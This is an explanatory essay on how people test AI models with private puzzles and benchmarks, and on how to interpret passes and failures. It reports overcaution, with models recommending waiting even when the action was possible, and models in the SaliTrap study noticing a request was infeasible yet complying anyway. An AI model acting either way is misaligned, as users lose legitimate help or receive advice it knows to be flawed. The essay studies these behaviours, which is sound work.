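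Old puzzles can also still distinguish between smaller, cheaper models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the model taking it, so a puzzle that is no longer useful for testing Claude Fable 5.2 may be ideal for a model that runs on a laptop. But companies tend to drop old tests from their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which Indian models report their strongest results. That makes it hard to tell how far behind the Indian models are.

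### Where harder puzzles can still come from

Most private puzzles are short, written entirely in text and easy to mark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argued that this format was obsolete, though it had served formal reasoning benchmarks well. Those benchmarks used problems that human experts could solve in several hours and models could not. The main example was GPQA, the graduate-level science test, which Epoch AI now calls "clearly saturated". According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), accuracy on GPQA rose from 38.8% at its release in 2023 to 79.7% by early 2025. Epoch AI also thinks that simple trick questions are getting harder to find.

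It recommends giving up at least one of four features: text only, short tasks, easy grading, and the requirement that experts can do better than the model. Giving up any of these takes more time or money than writing a riddle.

Using pictures is probably the easiest option for one person. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers in their test involved visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. For the key puzzle, the tester could replace the sentence about the sister with a photograph of a note on the fridge that says when she will be back with the key. The tester should also ask the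 model to read out the note in a separate conversation, so that a failure to read the handwriting isn't mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

Using pictures or games does not guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long. Epoch AI suggested that ARC-AGI arguably had room for improvement left in May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and Willison (2026) noted on 3 September that the benchmark had come out only in March.

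A private tester can make a task longer by having a model play a game ten times and measuring how much it improves between the first game and the tenth. In May, Epoch AI thought the existing evidence suggested that models could not get better at a game by playing it repeatedly, the way people do. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench*, Ou reports that in Epoch AI's later test, two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. The amount of improvement is still harder to saturate than a single pass or fail, but ten full games take much longer to run than ten short replies.

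A test can go beyond what people can do. Epoch AI, for example, collects unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. Most private testers couldn't write one, but they could use an optimisation problem, such as fitting as many deliveries as possible into a day with fixed opening hours. A program can count the deliveries, and the tester doesn't need to know the best possible answer. Eventually, though, all models may find that answer, and they will find it quickly if the problem is small.

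Testers can also use tasks whose answers are hard to grade. Epoch AI suggests relying on people who already judge such work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Models still seem to have plenty of room to improve on such tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A private tester could give models a task the tester has already done, then ask a colleague to compare the results without knowing who wrote which. Because the colleague's judgement replaces an answer key, it is worth having a second person mark some of the same answers to see how often the two agree.

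## What a pass or a failure says about a model

When a model gets a puzzle wrong, people usually go on to judge the model or the puzzle. In IBM's report on the car wash question, one social media user writes, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test." Another calls the question a "stupid and unclear example". We can't tell from a wrong answer alone which of them is right.

### What a failure can show

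A failure shows that a model did not solve the puzzle as the tester asked it, but not that it can't. Jo got Claude Sonnet 4.5 from never passing the car wash question to usually passing it by changing only the instructions. The boldest conclusion, that models do not reason, is too strong. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), an early paper on the question about Alice's brothers and sisters, has "Complete Reasoning Breakdown" in its subtitle. But the breakdown was not complete, since GPT-4 solved one version of the question almost every time and another almost never.

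Wu and colleagues took SaliTrap requests where a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked again with a gentle hint about feasibility. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 then rejected more than 90% of these requests. They also tried three general instructions on the whole benchmark with two models. Telling a model to check first whether the task was feasible helped most, and making it give a formal verdict helped least. There were no sensible requests as controls, so some of the gain could come from models objecting to everything more often.

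The claim that models reason unreliably is easier to defend. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that adversarial questions, designed to expose mistakes, give strong evidence that models lack robust competence at many language and reasoning tasks. GPT-4's uneven results on the Alice question fit this claim. A tester who tries only one wording of one puzzle has no such evidence, because unreliability only shows up across several versions.

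A model that scores 95% on a benchmark gets one question in 20 wrong, so a tester who looks for failures will find some even if the score is accurate. Even so, many people take a failure as proof that published scores overstate what models can do. SimpleBench's creator wrote in 2024 for Freethink, an online magazine, that the gap between people and models on his questions was "a far cry" from what headlines suggested. The best model then scored 27%. There are good reasons to distrust scores, which *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes as a mixture of memorisation, generalisation and reliance on surface patterns. But Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use, and most private puzzles have the same limitation.

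Showing that a score is too high requires a comparison, such as the one Li and colleagues made between puzzles and their controls. A model's ordinary pass rate exceeds its balanced score by

(pR − (1 − pA))/2

which is half the difference between how often it applies the hidden condition when there is none and how often it misses the condition when there is one. For GPT-5.4 this is (0.31 − 0.08)/2, or about 11 percentage points, the largest gap among the ten models. The smallest was about 4 points, for DeepSeek R1. So the ordinary score did flatter every model, but only by a moderate amount.

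What a single failure does establish is that this kind of slip still happens. People disagree about how much that matters.

### The case for taking easy failures seriously

Li and colleagues call the car wash question "diagnostic because it is easy". Anyone who knows what a car wash does can see that "walk" is wrong. But judging an answer to a graduate-level science question takes an expert, and even the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified missed many of its faults.

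Easy failures also show that a model's skill at hard problems does not guarantee skill at easy ones, as people would normally expect of a human expert. In May 2026, an Epoch AI essay on reasoning benchmarks reported that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed the writer's favourite question from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, although models had by then saturated GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) calls this pattern "a fundamental inconsistency". It also found that researchers could read people's difficulty ratings from models' internal activity, so the models carry information about what people find hard, even if their results don't follow it.

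This matters in practice because a user who cannot tell which tasks are easy for a model doesn't know which answers to check. Asking the model may not help. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models a graduate economics exam and had each one rate the difficulty of every task from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but for the rest, their ratings were barely related to how often they succeeded. Adding a red herring, a detail meant to mislead, hurt their performance most on the tasks they rated easy. The study shows that the weakness extends beyond riddles, but because the researcher planted the misleading details deliberately, it doesn't show how often such details mislead models in ordinary work.

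### The case against

Trick questions break the rules of ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people assume they are cooperating when they talk. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) summarises his principle as a shared awareness of what is suitable to say at each stage of a dialogue, and *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) describes his maxims as assumptions that speakers are accurate, concise, relevant and clear. If someone says that a car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, they imply that the distance matters and that both options would work. A listener who trusts the speaker might conclude that the car is already there, or that the speaker only wants to book a wash. The key puzzle misleads in the same way, because "now or tomorrow" implies that going now is possible.

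Marina Danilevsky, one of the IBM scientists, says these challenges test whether a model can work out what a user intends, which depends mostly on experience and on knowing the user. A doctor may understand what a patient needs better than the patient does, but a model answering a stranger's one-line question has much less information. Her colleague Chris Hay doubts that models should always ask for clarification, which he says "would get annoying really quickly".

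The argument from good faith would be stronger if models' stated reasons matched it. One reply in IBM's report recommended walking because starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer. It compared two ways of getting there and overlooked the stated purpose of washing the car, without suggesting any other purpose for the trip. A cooperative listener pays attention to what the speaker wants, and a friend who heard the key puzzle would probably say, "But your sister has the key." The argument is stronger for requests that nobody would make sincerely, such as asking how many umbrellas would prevent yesterday's rain.

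People fail these questions too. More than a quarter of people in Opper's poll chose to walk to the car wash, and Epoch AI's writer says that people also get his GSM8K question wrong. He compares models' failures to human cognitive biases, which often come from not thinking carefully enough. The comparison is useful, but models and people don't always fail the same questions. The altered riddles in Fascendini and colleagues' study, for example, were easier for people than the famous ones but harder for models. Someone checking a model's work therefore can't rely on their sense of where a person would make mistakes.

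Epoch AI's essay also says that the practical relevance of these failures is probably limited. The writer suspects that a model would be fairly good at catching such a mistake during a larger task, even if not straight away. The share of mistakes a model catches matters a great deal. In a made-up example, a job has 50 steps and a model makes a serious mistake on 1% of steps. About 39% of jobs will contain an uncorrected mistake if the model never catches one, compared with about 5% if it catches nine out of ten. A puzzle doesn't measure how often a model makes mistakes in everyday work or what share of them it catches.

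The little evidence available is mixed. Jo's follow-up question about how the car would get washed nearly always made Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct itself, so facing the consequence of a mistake can be enough. But Jo knew the answer and asked a pointed question. In SaliTrap, models often noticed the problem without prompting and carried on anyway. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a real product's long prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 fail most runs of a question it otherwise passed. The kind of task probably matters too. A model writing software can run the program and see it fail, but a model that only gives advice never finds out what happened when the user walked to the car wash.

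According to Epoch AI's essay, trick questions still have one use, which is to counter the strongest claims that AI is infallible. A single failure is enough to counter them.

### "50 times lower"

*The Anti-Overfitting LLM Logical Reasoning Test Series* is a website of original puzzles. In a March 2025 forum post announcing the site, its creator claimed that the real reasoning ability of public models was about 50 times lower than suggested by benchmarks such as the AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students.

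The creator wanted new questions that needed almost no knowledge and were as easy as possible for people, but that models still failed. On a ten-point scale of competition difficulty, AIME questions fall between 3 and 6, and the creator aimed for puzzles at about 1 or 2. Leading models were scoring 70–90% on the AIME, yet they could not reliably solve these puzzles.

When commenters asked what "50 times" meant, the creator replied that it was a probability derived from the normal distribution and referred to the proportion of people with scientific training who could solve a problem. The ratio would be about 50 if, say, 98% of them could solve a puzzle and 2% could solve an exam question. This compares how many people can solve each question and doesn't measure any model's ability. Even as a comparison of questions, it is arbitrary, because the odds of solving them would be 49 to 1 and 1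 to 49, and comparing those odds would make the puzzle 2,401 times easier. The creator also said that nearly everyone could solve a problem with a difficulty of zero standard deviations, but zero on a normal distribution is the average, which only half of people exceed.

Test scores can usually support the claim that one model is better than another, but not a claim about how many times better, whatever formula is used. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that "times better" needs a scale with a true zero and equal steps. Running speed has such a scale, but mathematical ability doesn't, so a person who gets 6 out of 10 on a test isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4.

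The choice of questions is just as serious a problem. The post proposed scoring question writers by

d/n²

where d is the models' error rate and n is the difficulty. A question of difficulty 1 that models fail half the time earns 0.5, while one of difficulty 3 that they always fail earns only 0.11. This rewards writers for finding the easiest question that a model gets wrong. Comparing such questions with an ordinary exam compares a model's worst results with its typical ones. The creator also described removing some questions after a model began to answer them correctly, and replacing them with similar ones that it failed. The site typically counts accuracy below 20% as zero, so a model that solves a puzzle one time in six can score the same as one that never does.

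The creator also assumed, without establishing it, that all the human participants could solve the puzzles comfortably. One commenter could barely understand a puzzle about an invisible bug that moves between balls, and would have tried to trap the bug by feeling for it. Another suggested that the writing style might be confusing the models.

At least one of the puzzles does have a simple solution. One of 13 balls is counterfeit and either lighter or heavier than the rest. The solver must find it with a balance and say which it is, but may weigh only one ball twice and the others at most once. The solver can weigh fresh pairs until one fails to balance, then weigh either ball from that pair against an unused one. If all six pairs balance, the last ball is the counterfeit, and weighing it against any other shows whether it is light or heavy. The classic version limits the number of weighings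 and is much harder. A commenter suspected that the models were following familiar puzzles too closely, which would fit the later results on altered riddles. The post therefore gave some evidence that models in early 2025 failed new versions of old puzzles, but none for the number 50.

### Do small tests agree with bigger ones?

Asking whether a car must be at a car wash looks like a test of common sense. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls this apparent fit between a test and the skill it is meant to measure face validity, and distinguishes it from predictive validity, which is how well a test predicts future performance. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether private puzzles rank models as broad benchmarks do or predict how useful a model is at work. The nearest evidence comes from larger tests.

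Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single "general capability" component accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on many benchmarks. SimpleBench, a set of about 200 trick questions, had a weight of 0.27 in this component, close to GPQA's 0.30 and above SWE-bench Verified's 0.23. Such a set can therefore track much of what other benchmarks measure. But Epoch AI filled in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike. The result also does not apply to a single question.

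Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Some pairs shared only five models, and with so few, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Epoch AI warns that including old and new models raises the correlation, because almost any test ranks a 2025 model above one from 2019. A tester usually wants to compare models released within a few months of each other, and benchmarks are likely to agree less on how to rank those.

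Tests of the same weakness can disagree. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had four models in common:

| | Selectivity (Li and colleagues) | Requests rejected (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.88 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.84 | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 41.2% |

The two rankings are almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.8. With four models, a correlation this low would happen by chance one time in six, but it is still some reason to doubt that one puzzle about hidden conditions can substitute for another. Tang found the same problem among individual questions. In BrainBench, at least one category contained both a question that all eight models always solved and one that none ever solved.

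*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models to see whether four established commonsense benchmarks predict performance on eight other tasks that need similar reasoning, such as understanding sarcasm or indirect requests. The benchmarks predicted performance fairly well on two tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about physical plausibility, but poorly on most of the others. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, compared with about 7.7 if the models were ranked at random. Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks predicted no better. The models were fairly old, some tasks had fewer than 100 questions, and none of the tasks was real work. Still, each benchmark has between about 1,000 and 10,000 questions, and a single puzzle is unlikely to predict more than they do.

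Simon Willison's pelican drawings are the best-known informal comparison of test results with usefulness. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026), he says that more useful models had mostly drawn better pelicans since he began in October 2024. The pattern did not hold in April 2026, when a model running on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, though he very much doubted that it was more useful. He then asked both for a flamingo on a unicycle, a test he had kept secret, and again preferred the small model's drawing. The small model seemed to be better at this sort of drawing but not better overall.

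Usefulness also depends on the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers, 86% of whom had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers also had language models rewrite programming problems for imaginary users and judge the answers from each user's point of view. For an imaginary beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems, 6% on problems rewritten without personalisation, and 77% on the personalised ones. Real beginners might judge differently, but two testers can evidently prefer different models without either being wrong. This is a reason to test a chatbot on one's own tasks, and it makes one person's ranking a weak guide for anyone else.

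### Wording the result

A tester should write that a model "did not" solve a puzzle, not that it "cannot", unless there is evidence for the stronger claim. The tester should also give the settings, since they can change the result. Words such as "understands" are risky even when the tester has also run a control version of the puzzle. Li and colleagues use "right for the wrong reason" only when a model answers the original correctly but gets the control version wrong, and they make no claim about what happens inside the model.

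A failed pair needs the most careful interpretation because a model can fail in several ways. It may give the cautious answer to both versions, give the tempting answer to both, or get both wrong. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B was overcautious on 19 pairs, the same number as Claude Opus 4.6, but it also missed the condition on 14 others, which Claude never did. Across all ten models, there was one case of a model getting both versions wrong.

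These sentences use made-up results for the key puzzle:

| Result | What the tester can write |
|---|---|
| A single failure | "Asked once at its default settings, Model A recommended going to the locksmith now, although the user did not have the key. One run does not show how often it does this." |
| A low pass rate | "Model A gave the right answer in 2 of 10 runs (95% interval: 6% to 51%). It probably gets this puzzle wrong more often than right at these settings." |
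| A failed pair, overcautious | "Model A recommended waiting in 10 of 10 runs without the key and 9 of 10 with it. Its perfect score on the original is not evidence that it noticed the missing key." |
| A failed pair, condition missed | "Model A recommended going now in 9 of 10 runs, whether or not the user had the key." |
| A pass after publication, siblings not tested | "Model B came out after the puzzle was published and passed 10 of 10 runs. It may have learned the puzzle or become better at such questions, and this result cannot separate the two." |
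| A pass after publication, siblings tested | "Model B passed 10 of 10 runs of the published puzzle and 36 of 40 runs of four unpublished siblings. Memorising the original is unlikely to explain most of this." |
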